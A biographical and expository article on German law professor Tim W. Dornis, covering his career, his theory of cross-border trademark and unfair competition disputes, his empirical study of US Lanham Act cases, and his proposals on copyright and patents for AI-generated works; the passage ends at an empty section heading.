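# Tim W. Dornis: career and work in private law, intellectual property and AI copyright

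## Education, legal practice and university posts

Tim W. Dornis is a German legal scholar who holds the Chair of Private Law and Intellectual Property Law at Leibniz University Hannover. Outside his discipline, he is best known for a 2024 study in which he and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober concluded that training generative AI (models that produce new text, images, music or video resembling their training data) infringes copyright. He had worked for years on trademarks and cross-border disputes before turning to that question, and had spent seven years as a practising lawyer, prosecutor and judge before he first held a chair.

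Five fields of law recur throughout his work. Private law governs dealings among people and companies, such as contracts, property and compensation for damage. Trademark law protects the names, logos and other signs that buyers use to tell one firm's goods from another's. Unfair competition law forbids dishonest market conduct, such as misleading advertising or disparaging a rival. Conflict of laws, also called private international law, determines which country's law governs a dispute that touches several countries. Copyright gives people who create texts, pictures, music and other works control, for a limited time, over who may copy and use them.

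Nearly all the dates below come from profiles on university websites. The fullest is *Prof. Dr. Tim W. Dornis, J.S.M. (Stanford)*, on the site of the L3S research centre in Hannover, which gives a month for almost every post. Leuphana University Lüneburg, his previous employer, keeps an older version of the same list. Professors normally supply such texts themselves, so the agreement between the two is not an independent check. This matters little for dates of employment but more for details such as exam rankings.

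### Training in Tübingen and New York

Dornis studied law and economics at the University of Tübingen from April 1995 to June 1999. German law students at that time finished with the first state examination instead of an ordinary university degree. Each federal state's justice administration ran its own examination (in this case Baden-Württemberg's), which L3S translates for American readers as the equivalent of a J.D., the standard US law degree. To qualify as lawyers, candidates must then complete the Referendariat, two years of practical training in turn at a court, a public prosecutor's office, an administrative authority and a law firm, and pass the second state examination. Germany has a single qualification for attorneys, prosecutors and judges, so anyone who passes may enter any of these professions.

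Dornis did his Referendariat at the District Court of Tübingen from October 1999 to October 2001, with one stage at the law firm Clayton Utz in Sydney, and took the second state examination in Stuttgart in October 2001. According to L3S, he finished in the top 1 percent of the state in both examinations. This counts for more in Germany than in most countries, because justice ministries choose new judges largely by their grades in these two exams, and the big commercial firms and law faculties look at the same grades. A result at that level leaves every legal career open, and Dornis later worked in most of them.

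He started in a research post at Tübingen, from October 2001 to July 2002, and then took a one-year master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Columbia University in New York. Columbia named him a James Kent Scholar, its highest academic distinction. He passed the New York bar exam and is licensed to practise there. Leuphana lists a 2003 Alfred Gleiss scholarship, named after the founder of Gleiss Lutz, the law firm he joined a year later. Before joining the firm, he was a senior research associate at the University of Augsburg from August 2003 to June 2004.

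He received his doctorate from Tübingen in November 2004, four months after joining the law firm. Wolfgang Ernst supervised the thesis, and the faculty gave it the top grade, summa cum laude. It appeared in Cologne as *Kaufpreiszahlung auf Notaranderkonto* (2005), a 159-page book in the series of the German association for notarial law. The German National Library also dates the dissertation to 2005. Presumably its cataloguers used the year the book was published, and his CV uses the year the degree was awarded.

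The subject is how a buyer of land pays through a notary's escrow account. In Germany, a notary has to record every sale of land, and the buyer becomes the owner only once the land register shows the change, which can take a while. The buyer wants the transfer to be safe before paying, while the seller wants the money before giving up the land. One solution is for the buyer to pay the notary, who holds the money and releases it to the seller when the agreed conditions are met.

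That leaves an interval in which the money has left the buyer but has not reached the seller, which raises the question of whether the buyer has legally paid. If a creditor of the seller wants to seize the price during this interval, it matters whether the creditor goes after the seller's claim against the buyer or the seller's claim against the notary. Somebody may also go bankrupt while the money is in the account. The first part of *Kaufpreiszahlung Auf Notaranderkonto* covers performance, the passing of risk, assignment, seizure and insolvency for the simple case of a buyer and a seller. A second part adds third parties, above all the lender who finances the purchase, and returns to risk and insolvency.

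Leuphana lists two prizes for Dornis in 2005, the Deutsche Bank Real Estate research prize and the Reinhold and Maria Teufel prize, but does not name the work that earned them. The real estate prize was very probably for his book on land purchases, which came out the same year. There is less evidence about which work earned the Teufel prize.

### From the law firm to the bench, and back to scholarship

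From July 2004 to June 2006 Dornis was an attorney in the intellectual property and litigation department of Gleiss Lutz in Stuttgart. He then changed to the state's side and served until July 2011 as a judge and public prosecutor in the same city, with intellectual property, banking and insurance law as his subjects. The double title looks odd to a reader from a common-law country, where judges are mostly senior lawyers who reach the bench late. In Germany people enter the judiciary young, as a career, and Baden-Württemberg moves its recruits between the courts and the prosecution service. NYU Law's *Paris Faculty Bios* describe him as a tenured civil-law judge who also held positions in the Department of Justice. (L3S calls his court the District Court of Stuttgart and Dornis himself calls it the Regional Court. These are two translations of the same German word, Landgericht.)

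In *Wenn Werbung vergleicht*, a 2017 portrait by his university, Leuphana, Dornis said that basic questions had always interested him, but that he went into practice first to see how law works in real life. He believed that nobody can understand or explain a legal problem without keeping reality in view. He left practice because he kept meeting questions that he had no time to pursue as an attorney or as a judge. He had started with individual publications, which grew into a habilitation that he wrote on the side.

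The habilitation is the qualification after the doctorate, usually a second book-length thesis, that traditionally opens the way to a professorship in German-speaking countries. Candidates normally write the thesis over several years as salaried assistants to a professor, but Dornis began his while working as a judge in Stuttgart. In the preface to the resulting book (*Acknowledgments*), Dornis (2017) wrote that the project had begun almost ten years earlier as mere curiosity about cross-border trademark and unfair competition disputes. The topic needed much more work than he could do as a judge, and his "fascination (not to say obsession)" drew him back toward full-time academic life.

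The two accounts are broadly consistent, though Leuphana's portrait makes Dornis's break with scholarship look sharper than it was. By 2004 he had a doctorate with the highest grade and had held research posts at two universities, and in both texts he speaks of returning to scholarship.

He advanced the project during two stays in the United States. From August 2008 to July 2009 he was a fellow of the Stanford Program in International Legal Studies, supervised by Mark Lemley, one of the best-known American scholars of intellectual property. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, paid for the year with a full scholarship. Leuphana's project list gives the topic as "Transnational Goodwill", goodwill being the reputation with customers that a trademark carries. He also received a J.S.M., a research master's in law, from Stanford, and still puts it after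 his name. His CV shows his judicial post continuing through this year, so he was presumably on leave from the court.

His second stay was at New York University from August to December 2011, as a "Global Fellow from Practice and Government" in the Hauser Global Law School Program. His faculty sponsor was the trademark scholar Barton Beebe, and his project examined how trademark law changed from protecting property to regulating markets across borders. Dornis later credited Lemley and Beebe with forming his understanding of intellectual property law. He also presented parts of the book at Berkeley in 2009 and, in 2011, at a colloquium for habilitation candidates at the Max Planck Institute for comparative and private international law.

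The University of Zurich accepted the thesis in May 2014. Dornis thanked his adviser, Andreas Heinemann, for taking on such an ambitious project when expectations were still modest. The habilitation gave Dornis the *venia legendi*, the formal permission to teach, in private law, private international law, comparative law, trade law, economic law and intellectual property law. Cambridge University Press published the thesis in 2017, with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation to make it free to read.

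### Lüneburg, Leipzig and Hannover

By then Dornis had been a professor for almost three years, although the habilitation usually comes first. German university law accepts equivalent achievements, but law faculties have kept to the traditional route longer than most others. Leuphana had advertised a professorship while he was working as a judge and writing on the side, and in the 2017 portrait he described it as his chance to return fully to scholarship.

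Sources differ on when Dornis arrived at Leuphana. L3S dates his professorship from August 2011, while his Leuphana profile and the portrait both give 2012 as the year he joined the faculty. According to an old teaching note on the profile, he was at New York University until the end of December 2011 and was to start teaching in January 2012, with an introduction to US common law and a course on drafting contracts and other legal arrangements. So his appointment dates from August 2011 and his work in Lüneburg from 2012.

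The chair covered private law, international private and economic law, and comparative law, according to the author's note in Dornis, *Trademark and Unfair Competition Conflicts*. The post required him to teach and write well beyond trademarks. In 2020, for example, he contributed 50 pages on section 284 of the German Civil Code to one of the large commentaries, which explain a statute provision by provision and which German judges and lawyers consult daily. Section 284 lets a party to a broken contract recover money spent in reliance on it. He and Axel Halfmeier also wrote a later commentary, dated 2026, on conflict of laws in financial markets.

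In December 2015 the University of Leipzig offered Dornis a tenured chair in private law and European and international commercial law. German universities rank the candidates for a chair and then issue a "call" to the first on the list, who may decline. Leuphana's list of distinctions says he was ranked first for a post at W3, the highest professorial pay grade. The entry doesn't name the university, but the date and subjects match Leipzig's. He stayed in Lüneburg and has not publicly given a reason. In the portrait two years later, he said that large, traditional faculties have better established structures for legal scholars, and that the coming years would be decisive for building up research at Lüneburg's young law school.

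He stayed four more years, and from April 2020 he held an office in Leuphana's Graduate School. He left both that post and his professorship in October 2021. Since November 2021 he has held the chair in Hannover, where he is a member of the university's Institute of Law and Technology. He is also a member of L3S. His L3S profile lists his research interests as intellectual property, artificial intelligence and digitalization, international private and commercial law, and comparative law and legal economics.

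### Visiting and honorary posts

Besides his two chairs, Dornis has held several smaller appointments abroad. The earliest is a visiting professorship in the law department of the University of Verona. Leuphana's profile gives its start as 2015 in the running text but May 2016 in the list below, and L3S also gives May 2016. The more exact date is probably the better one, although a first visit in 2015 and a formal appointment the next year would explain both. He taught there in the early summer of 2019, at a summer school that Verona ran with the University of Pittsburgh, using the slides in Dornis (2019), *Artificial Intelligence & Intellectual Property*.

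Since spring 2018 he has also been a Global Professor of Law at NYU Law in Paris, a programme of New York University's law school. In May 2018 he spent a month in New York as scholar-in-residence at the law school's centre for transnational litigation, arbitration and commercial law. Leuphana had announced that invitation in November 2016, in Stahl (2016), *Prof. Dornis erhält Einladung als Scholar-in-Residence an die NYU School of Law*. Two days earlier, Stahl (2016), *Prof. Dornis erhält Einladung als Gastprofessor an die UC Davis*, had reported an invitation to be a visiting professor at the University of California, Davis, in the academic year 2018/19. Neither version of the CV includes a stay at Davis, so he may never have taken up the post.

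Dornis received two appointments in 2021. He was a non-resident fellow at Stanford's Transatlantic Technology Law Forum from June 2021 to August 2022, and moved to Hannover during that time. The University of Zurich, where he had written his habilitation, gave him a title that L3S translates as "honorary professor". The university's page *Titularprofessorinnen und -professoren* lists him as a Titularprofessor, a title Swiss universities give to qualified scholars who do not hold one of their chairs. His subjects there are civil law, private international law and comparative law, commercial and business law, and intellectual property law.

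None of these positions appears to have changed in 2026. Zurich still listed him in April, and in early December NYU Law still described him as holder of the Hannover chair, Global Professor in Paris, visiting professor at Verona and honorary professor at Zurich.

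## Trademarks, unfair competition and cross-border disputes

Suppose a shop in country A sells lamps under the name Lumo, which nobody else uses there. In country B, another company owns Lumo as a trademark for lamps. The shop sets up a website that people in B visit. If the trademark owner sues, the court must decide which country's law applies and how far its order may reach, because shutting down the website would protect the mark in B but would also stop the shop from using the site in A, where doing so is legal.

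*Trademark and Unfair Competition Conflicts*, the 2017 book that grew out of Dornis's Zurich habilitation, is about cross-border trademark and unfair competition disputes. It opens with a real case. The Japanese retailer Delica sold clothes for young women under the name Cecil McBee, which is also the name of an American jazz musician. Delica had shops only in Japan and did not sell abroad, but it ran the website cecilmcbee.net. McBee asked the Japanese courts to cancel the trademark, lost, and then sued in a US federal court.

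Dornis sees problems with both obvious answers to how far a country's rights should reach. Stopping them at the border would leave many owners without a remedy against harm that starts abroad. But if every country extended its rights to whatever hurts its own firms, anyone with a website would face the laws of the whole world at once, which he compares to Hobbes's war of all against all.

Leuphana's profile of Dornis describes his approach as historical, comparative and interdisciplinary, drawing on economics, empirical social science and theories of how law evolves. He uses most of these in the book. He goes back to the nineteenth century to explain why German and American courts came to differ so much, turns to economics to find out what both bodies of law protect, and counts US decisions to see what judges do in practice.

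### How Germany and the United States diverged

For a time in the nineteenth century, German lawyers followed the jurist Josef Kohler, who treated a trademark as part of its owner's personality and therefore as a right that held worldwide. They later returned to the older idea that a trademark is a privilege, which a state can grant only on its own territory. German law also drew a sharp line between trademarks, which became property, and unfair competition law, which began as a branch of tort (the law of civil wrongs) and gradually took on the protection of consumers and the public.

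This split remains in the EU's Rome II Regulation, which determines the law that applies to non-contractual claims. Trademarks come under the country-of-protection principle, which means a court judges the right by the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. A company with marks in five countries therefore has five separate rights, and a court has to assess its claim separately for each country. For unfair competition, most European lawyers read the regulation as applying the law of the market where the competitors' interests collide.

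American law developed differently, and Dornis traces its approach back to England. English judges at first acted only against fraud. In 1742 a court refused to protect a maker's stamp on playing cards, mainly because it disliked the royal monopoly behind the stamp. In 1838 the Lord Chancellor protected the marks on a firm's steel without any proof of fraud, and by 1863 judges were openly describing marks as property. American courts tied this property right to the trader's goodwill. On this basis, the US Supreme Court reasoned in 1916 that a trademark "acknowledges no territorial boundaries" and extends to every market where buyers know the goods, because the law protects the trade and not the mark.

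The justices were thinking mainly of markets within the United States. In 1952, though, the Supreme Court decided *Steele v. Bulova*. Bulova, an American watchmaker, had registered its name in the United States but not in Mexico. Sidney Steele, a Texan, registered it in Mexico, assembled watches there from Swiss and American parts, and sold them as Bulovas. He sold them only in Mexico, but some reached the United States. The Court held that the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946, covered Steele's conduct.

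Dornis's reading of *Steele* is the most original piece of history in the book's American chapter. He goes back to the older cases about lost foreign trade that the majority relied on. In one, from 1907, an American firm shipped oil to Germany and put a rival's mark on the barrels only after they had arrived. The court found an injury in the United States because the rival's export business shrank. In another, from 1944, the court would not bar a cosmetics firm from countries where the plaintiff had shown neither existing trade nor any likelihood of it, such as Turkey. The court reasoned that sales there did the plaintiff no damage, whereas a German lawyer would first have said that American rights do not extend to those countries. In Dornis's view, *Steele* brought into modern law this idea that goodwill follows trade, and left political borders out of the analysis.

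Lower courts drew three factors from *Steele*, which they combined in different ways: the defendant's nationality, the effects on US commerce, and any conflict with foreign law. In 1956 a New York appeals court declined to apply US law to a Canadian store that held a Canadian registration for the name Vanity Fair. In 1983 an appeals court in the South applied US law to rice that an American cooperative had sold only in Saudi Arabia, although none of it came back to the United States.

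### The doubt about trademarks as property

Legal scholars have proposed many solutions, which Dornis (2017) reviews in the book's third chapter, *A Ragged Landscape of Theories*. He accepts applying B's law to B's market, but objects to the formal notion of property that usually accompanies the country-of-protection principle. If a trademark is a thing located in B, it seems to follow that only someone acting in B can infringe it. The Lumo shop runs its website from A, so the owner of the B trademark may have no protection, no matter how many buyers in B confuse the two firms.

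Germany's Federal Court of Justice has already loosened this requirement. In *Hotel Maritime*, it accepted that effects in Germany can be enough without any act there, provided the commercial link to Germany is sufficiently strong. Dornis calls the decision groundbreaking.

Dornis is more critical of Heimo Schack, a German scholar who would limit the protection of registered marks to national borders but let protection for marks acquired through use extend across them. Schack argues that the state creates a registered right, whereas a reputation earned in the market exists before any law recognizes it. Dornis replies that protecting such a reputation is just as much a decision of the legislature as running a register, so neither kind of right can extend further than the law that grants it. The same sign may also come under trademark law in one country and unfair competition law in another,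 and it is hard to see why that classification should decide whether protection crosses a border.

Dornis also rejects the American habit of starting from the court's own law, because judges who do so tend to neglect what other countries want to regulate. He doesn't expect much from a uniform law for the internet either, because it would have no clear authority behind it. He likes Otto Sandrock's proposal best, which would treat trademarks and unfair competition alike and keep the law of the protecting country, regardless of where the defendant acted.

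Dornis gives an economic reason for treating trademark and unfair competition law alike. He argues that both protect the information people use to decide what to buy, which he calls the market's information infrastructure. A trademark helps a buyer find the lamp she liked last time, and a misleading advertisement interferes with the same choice. Patents and copyright differ from trademarks because they reward people for producing something new. Dornis thinks that grouping them all as intellectual property has misled lawyers.

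The theory fits ordinary confusion between brands very well, but it fits luxury brands less neatly because courts also protect their image when nobody is confused. Dornis puts this image in a separate category, "surplus goodwill", distinct from the "navigation goodwill" that guides buyers to a product. He includes surplus goodwill in the system, but explaining why prestige is information takes some effort.

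### The rule of alternatives

Under Dornis's "rule of alternatives", a court applies the law of the market in which buyers were choosing between competing offers when the sign or advertisement influenced them, regardless of where the seller's computer is. The rule is based on the idea that if the law protects buyers' decisions, the place of the decision should determine which law applies.

Finding that market can be difficult. In Germany's Gran Canaria cases, for example, sellers advertised goods to German tourists on the Spanish island but delivered them in Germany. Dornis examines the steps by which such a buyer reaches a decision and the alternative purchases available along the way. He applies the rule to comparative and misleading advertising, confusingly similar trademarks and false indications of geographical origin. He also extends it to some disputes that concern competitors more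 directly, such as those over luring away a rival's employees.

The rule identifies the kind of effect that matters but not how much is enough, so Dornis turns to comity, the respect that courts of one country show for the laws and interests of another. The idea goes back to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Ulrich Huber, and Dornis says it has always been too vague to guide anyone in practice. In *International Comity*, the book's fifth chapter, he notes that European lawyers hesitate to use it even as a tool of analysis. Under his narrower version, a court should restrain itself when the defendant could not foresee the effects in the court's country, or when those effects are too slight. If the defendant intended the effects, the court may presume that they suffice. If the defendant could not avoid them, that weighs against applying the law. The court should also fit the remedy to the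 facts instead of banning everything.

If the Lumo shop ships to B, quotes prices in B's currency and advertises there, it is clearly seeking customers in B, who can now choose between its lamps and those of local sellers. B's law then applies, and a court in B can forbid sales to B. But the court has no good reason to forbid sales in A, where the shop's use of the name is lawful.

If the shop delivers only within A, somebody in B may see the website and may even think of the other Lumo, but cannot order the lamp in place of a local one. B's law should then normally not apply. A harder, intermediate case is a shop that has never sought customers in B but occasionally posts a parcel there. Perhaps the court should order only a notice on the website or an end to those deliveries.

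Delica looks much like the shop that delivers only within its own country, so US law probably would not have applied to it under Dornis's rule. The American appeals court also ruled against McBee on this point in 2005, but it did so by asking whether a foreign defendant's conduct had substantial effects on US commerce.

The self-restraint step is the weaker half of the proposal. A shop owner wants to know in advance which laws to obey, but judges have considerable discretion over what counts as "too slight" or "unavoidable." Dornis's presumptions about intent help most in the easy cases. He criticizes the older doctrine of comity for similar vagueness.

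### Counting the decisions after Steele

Most writing on the reach of US trademark law discusses *Steele* and a few appeals court rulings. Dornis wanted to know what the rest of the courts were doing. *Case Selection and Coding*, the book's Appendix A, describes his procedure. He searched two legal databases for trademark and unfair competition decisions that mentioned extraterritoriality or Bulova, and the searches returned 1,312 and 1,328 results. He merged the lists, read through them, and dropped cases about other subjects, such as copyright or securities, internet domain name disputes, which a separate statute covers, and opinions that mentioned the question without analysing it.

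That left 140 opinions from January 1952 to November 2014, listed in Appendix B. A majority and a dissent in the same case count as separate opinions. Dornis coded them in three rounds, and research assistants who had not taken part in the coding then checked it. For each opinion he recorded, among other things, whether the court applied the Lanham Act and how it assessed each of the three factors.

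| How the court treated the three factors | Opinions | Applied US law | Did not apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointed the same way | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Tested all three, with mixed results | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Left at least one open | 80 | 41 | 35 |

(Dornis set aside four opinions in the last group as unusual.)

The last row covers opinions in which the factors disagreed or the court skipped some of them. In the 76 usable opinions, courts did not address the effects on US commerce in 26 percent, the defendant's nationality in 64 percent and conflicts with foreign law in 72 percent. In 33, they decided on effects alone. Dornis concludes that effects are in practice a condition for applying US law. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since 10 of the 41 opinions that applied US law contain no express finding of effects. He explains these as outliers, several of them from the long-running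 litigation over rice in Saudi Arabia.

Dornis also examined what courts counted as an effect. In 59 of the 140 opinions, they considered harm abroad, such as lost sales in Mexico or confused buyers in Japan. US law applied in 73 percent of these, compared with 59 percent of all 140, which works out at 49 percent for the other 81. This difference fits his claim that courts treat American goodwill as extending abroad with the trade. It does not establish that this reasoning caused the results, because a judge who already wants to stop a pirate has reason to mention the sales lost abroad. Dornis also acknowledges that many disputes end in a settlement or an unpublished ruling. In the book he calls the exercise a "bird's-eye view" rather than an empirical study.

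Dornis was less modest about the count in *Behind the Steele Curtain* (2020), where he extended it to 2016 and called it an empirical study. He concluded that much of the accepted view of these cases is doubtful or wrong, and that courts must limit the Lanham Act's reach, which he considers harmful to competition. He had presented the study under the same title at a Cambridge seminar (Dornis, 2017).

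A rate of 59 percent is neither too high nor too low in itself, so it cannot justify that demand alone. Dornis gives his argument for it in the book. Extending trademark rights within the United States harms Americans as well as benefiting them, and judges have worried about monopolies for decades. When courts extend the same rights abroad, the benefits appear to stay at home while the harm falls on foreigners. Dornis thinks this explains why judges have been much less careful about extending rights abroad.

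In 2023 the Supreme Court limited the Lanham Act's reach abroad in *Abitron v. Hetronic*. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had sued former distributors who sold copies mostly in Europe. The appeals court applied the act to the foreign sales but narrowed a worldwide ban to the countries where Hetronic did business, the National Law Review reported. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside, holding that the act's main infringement provisions apply only where the defendant uses the mark in commerce within the United States. *Sidestepping Sovereign Trademark Territorialism*, a student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, describes the result as the effective end of the act's extraterritorial application.

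The Court showed the restraint that Dornis had called for, but it used a different test from his. Five justices made the place of the defendant's conduct decisive, much like the old German approach that he criticizes. The other four agreed with the outcome but would have asked whether American consumers were likely to be confused, which is closer to his view. A foreign seller who confuses American buyers without using the mark in American commerce can now escape these provisions, which is underprotection by his standards. The Court did not overrule *Steele*, but the three-factor test whose applications he had spent years counting no longer decides such cases.

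### Reception of the book

Jochen Glöckner, a law professor in Konstanz, gave the book a six-page review. In the passage that Cambridge University Press prints on its page for Dornis, he calls it a landmark and praises it for making German and European sources accessible to common lawyers, and American sources accessible to civil lawyers. On the book's most contentious point, Glöckner (2017) hoped it would make Europeans ask whether treating trademarks as property under the country-of-protection principle was a case of the emperor's new clothes. Publishers choose the most favourable lines, so this is good evidence that Glöckner admired the book, but not of how others received it.

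The book was shortlisted for the 2018 Private Law Prize of the St Petersburg International Legal Forum. In *Out now*, Weller (2017) announced it to specialists on the blog *Conflict of Laws*, using the publisher's description. Neither the shortlisting nor the announcement is a test of the rule of alternatives. The EU still has separate provisions for trademarks and unfair competition, and the US Supreme Court has taken its own approach.

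### Newcomers, famous brands and a colour

The book's view of trademarks as information also bears on the purely domestic question of whether a company may use a rival's famous name in its own advertising. Dornis and Thomas Wein, an economist at Lüneburg, examined this question in a *Penn State Law Review* article, *Trademarks, Comparative Advertising, and Product Imitations*. In his 2017 interview with Leuphana, Dornis explained that a famous brand carries an image that took years and a lot of money to build. Coca-Cola may suggest sun, beaches and youth, and Apple clever technology and good design. A newcomer can hardly get noticed alongside the big firms, so it compares itself with them in the hope of attracting attention.

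His example is a television commercial for Renault, an established carmaker that was not yet widely known for safety. In the commercial, a Bavarian sausage, a piece of sushi and a Swedish crispbread hit a wall, as if in a crash test, and burst. A French baguette then hit the wall and bounced back almost intact. The foods represented German, Japanese and Swedish carmakers clearly enough that the commercial did not need to name them.

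Established firms tend to answer that they paid for the image and that its value should belong to them alone. Dornis does not think the law can accept this in every case. Whether an advertiser's comparison is lawful depends on how it is made. False or misleading claims are unlawful, and so is disparaging a competitor. Using a famous name merely to attract more hits from search engines can also create legal problems. This fits the book's theory, because an honest comparison gives buyers more information, while a false one makes their information less reliable. It is harder to judge an advertiser who says nothing false but borrows some of the famous brand's prestige, and the argument about information helps less there.

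Colours raise a similar problem, since there are few of them and a company that owns one keeps it from others. Dornis wrote a chapter about this for a 2022 book on the excesses of intellectual property. Leuphana lists the chapter as *Protection of Colour Per Se: Or, #FreeThePink and the Battle over "Magenta"*. The hashtag comes from a campaign by the insurance company Lemonade against Deutsche Telekom, which claims magenta as its trademark.

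Dornis's work on conflict of laws has moved beyond trademarks. His 2026 commentary on financial markets, with Axel Halfmeier, has 779 numbered paragraphs.

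## Works and inventions made with AI

Before Dornis argued that training AI models infringes copyright, he spent about two years on the question of who, if anyone, should own what a machine produces. In a footnote to *Artificial Creativity*, Dornis (2020) set aside whether AI output can infringe the rights in an earlier work, who would then be liable and what defences they might have.

The earliest dated sign of his interest in AI is the set of slides on AI and intellectual property from the Verona summer school in 2019. In 2020 the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* published two long articles by him, the first on copyright (listed on the journal's website as *AI Creativity*) and the second, in the autumn, on patents. Leuphana records talks by him on artificial creativity on 3 December 2020 and on "creation without a creator" on 15 December. He reused the latter phrase in the title of a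 June 2021 article in GRUR, a German intellectual property journal. *Of "Authorless Works" and "Inventions without Inventor"*, written in English, appeared in the *European Intellectual Property Review* the same year.

Dornis doesn't give a personal reason for taking up the new subject in either Yale article, though in both he complains that lawyers have neglected it. He had already worked on copyright, publishing two pieces on its economics in 2018.

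### Works without an author

Copyright law almost everywhere requires a human author. In Germany, a work has to be a "personal intellectual creation". The EU's Court of Justice looks for free and creative choices that give the work a personal touch. The US Copyright Office registers only what human beings have created, and an American court rejected a copyright claim brought on behalf of a monkey that had photographed itself.

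Britain is the best-known exception. Its 1988 copyright act protects computer-generated works for fifty years and treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for the work as its author. Dornis thinks this rule rarely helps when the AI is autonomous, because nobody has arranged much beyond switching it on.

Dornis calls AI autonomous when training has taken it so far beyond its original design that none of the people involved could direct or predict the particular result. He does not mean that it is conscious. A composer who uses music software is still the author, as a photographer is. His main example of autonomous AI is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait in an eighteenth-century style that sold for $432,500 at Christie's. It came from a neural network with two parts. One part produced new portraits, the other compared them with real ones and rejected those that looked false, and both changed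 a little after each round. People had chosen the design and the data but had not composed the picture. Dornis compares them to parents, who cannot claim to have painted what their child paints. He calls such products "emergent works", a term he takes from American scholarship, including Boyden's *Emergent Works* (2016).

The whole argument depends on this idea of autonomy, which is also the easiest part to attack. Dornis cites Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who hold that a machine has no creativity of its own and that whatever looks creative comes from its programmers or users. They point out that nature photographers can be authors without a direct link between their minds and what the picture shows. Unpredictability seems a poor test, since a painter who flings paint at a canvas cannot predict where every drop will land. Dornis's argument is stronger when he asks who made the choices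 that the law regards as creative. It is hard to name anyone who made them for the portrait, although somebody did decide which image to print and sell.

He also insists that autonomy has no degrees. Either the machine made the work alone, or a human contributed something creative and the result is partly human. He evidently felt that others had misunderstood the concept, because he promises a "clarification" of AI autonomy in the title of his 2021 German article and writes of "muddy waters" in the English one.

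### A smaller right for machine output

A work without an author has no copyright, so anyone may copy it. European law also has neighbouring rights, which are weaker rights for things like sound recordings, films and databases, and Dornis first considers whether these could protect works made by AI. Oddly, he finds that a recording made by an AI might qualify, but the AI's composition, the more creative product, would not.

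Dornis treats unfair competition law as a fallback until legislators act, but he doesn't expect much from it. German and American judges rarely forbid copying that the intellectual property statutes allow. In 2010, for instance, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a website earn advertising money from videos of amateur football, because the association that ran the league could continue to do so anyway.

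Dornis therefore proposes a new neighbouring right for emergent works. Owners could sell it freely, and it would not include the moral rights that protect an author's personal bond with a work. Courts would judge creativity by the product alone. He leaves the term of protection open but wants it well below 25 years, and thinks the 15-year term for databases may be the closest model.

The right would belong to whoever has the "power of disposition" over the AI, meaning the person who may decide when it runs and who pays to run it. Most scholars who favoured protection had suggested giving it to the programmer, the user or the investor.

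Dornis discusses a composing program. A hotel might lease one for its lobby, where a receptionist presses a button and the program chooses the melody, key, harmony and rhythm. The programmer would be the author if she had written the melodies into the software and left only standard chords to the program. Because she did not, the hotel next door can use the tune without paying under present law.

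Under Dornis's proposal, a court would ask whether the melody would be creative enough for copyright if a person had written it. A copy of an existing song would fail. If the melody passes, the hotel gets a neighbouring right in it. The receptionist does not get the right because she only acted for her employer. The programmer does not get it because, if she owned every tune, she would have to monitor what all her customers' machines produced. The hotel keeps its right after the lease ends. If it sues its neighbour, it has to disclose at the start of the case that an AI composed the melody, and it loses the right if it lies. If the hotel's pianist improvised along with the program, the pianist would have copyright in one part of the music and the hotel would have a neighbouring right in the other.

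The rules work less well for somebody who types a request for a sad waltz into an online service. The copyright article defines power of disposition as possessing the hardware and having a licence for the software, and a subscriber doesn't possess the hardware. The patent article defines it more loosely, as the legal right and actual capacity to use the AI, which can include customers of cloud services. Neither definition settles whether the request was a creative contribution. A one-line request probably isn't, but a yes-or-no concept of autonomy gives little guidance when the user has made twenty rounds of corrections.

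### Does a machine need an incentive?

The usual economic case for copyright is that people create more if they can stop others from copying their work. Money doesn't motivate computers, so many scholars concluded that computer output needs no protection. Dornis replies that the incentive is for the people who build the AI. But those people already have rights in their software, and critics say that rights in the output as well would reward them twice.

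Dornis argues that a buyer will pay more for a composing program if competitors cannot copy its tunes. Without that protection, the developer earns less and fewer people will invest in such programs. Dornis can therefore give the right to the hotel and still claim to reward the developer, who receives part of the right's value through the price of the lease.

The argument seems too broad, because by the same logic Apple could claim a right in whatever people create on an iPhone. Dornis says that a user's own creativity breaks the link between the tool and what is made with it, whereas autonomous AI keeps them connected. He credits this distinction to Mark Lemley, his former supervisor at Stanford, and adds that Lemley does not agree.

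Protecting output would raise the price of the machine, but that doesn't show that developers earn too little without protection. Dornis admits that nobody had the data to settle this, but he puts the burden of proof on those who oppose protection, which favors his own position. Companies have since invested enormous sums in generative AI without any general copyright in its output, so the shortage of investment he feared has not appeared.

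His second argument has held up better over time. If AI works get no protection, people will pass them off as their own to obtain full copyright, and they will be very hard to catch because the evidence is private. A smaller right would reduce the temptation but, as he concedes, would not remove it, because full copyright would still be worth more.

Later writers have not been persuaded. In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă would leave AI-generated art in the public domain for now. Blaszczyk (2023) goes further in *Impossibility of Emergent Works' Protection in U.S. and EU Copyright Law*, arguing that without an author there is no original expression for copyright to protect. Dornis largely accepts this for copyright in the strict sense, so he chose a kind of right that does not need an author.

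Dornis's copyright article does little for human artists, which may surprise readers who know him from the training debate. He foresees lost jobs, a few dominant companies and a culture in which AI increasingly builds on AI. He considers none of this particularly urgent, doubts that copyright could stop it, and wants lawmakers to focus on the development of the AI industry.

### Inventions without an inventor

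A patent gives an inventor up to twenty years of exclusive control over a technical solution in return for publishing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation: The End of Patent Law as We Know It* (Dornis, 2020) deals mainly with American law.

Under American law, only humans can be inventors, and the decisive step is "conception", which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Courts have held that a person does not become an inventor merely by paying for the research, explaining what is already known or naming the desired result.

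Dornis applies this to the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush. Stephen Thaler, an AI developer, gave his "Creativity Machine" information about existing toothbrushes and how they worked, and its neural network produced the design. The patent application named Thaler as the inventor. On a strict reading he was not the inventor, because he supplied only the task and the known facts. Nobody else had conceived the brush either, so the design should have been free for anyone to use.

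In 2018, experts from the five largest patent offices agreed that existing law could handle inventions made with AI, since a human still has to pose the problem. In practice, according to Dornis, the first person to recognize the machine's solution counts as the inventor. Defenders of this rule point to accidental discoveries, which are patentable even though the discoverer had no flash of genius. Dornis objects that the rule encourages false entries in the patent register and disputes over who noticed the solution first. Under the rule, machine inventions also receive full patents without anyone having asked whether they deserve them. His reading of conception is persuasive, because asking a colleague for a result does not make someone an inventor, and it is hard to see why asking a computer should.

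### What is obvious when everyone has AI?

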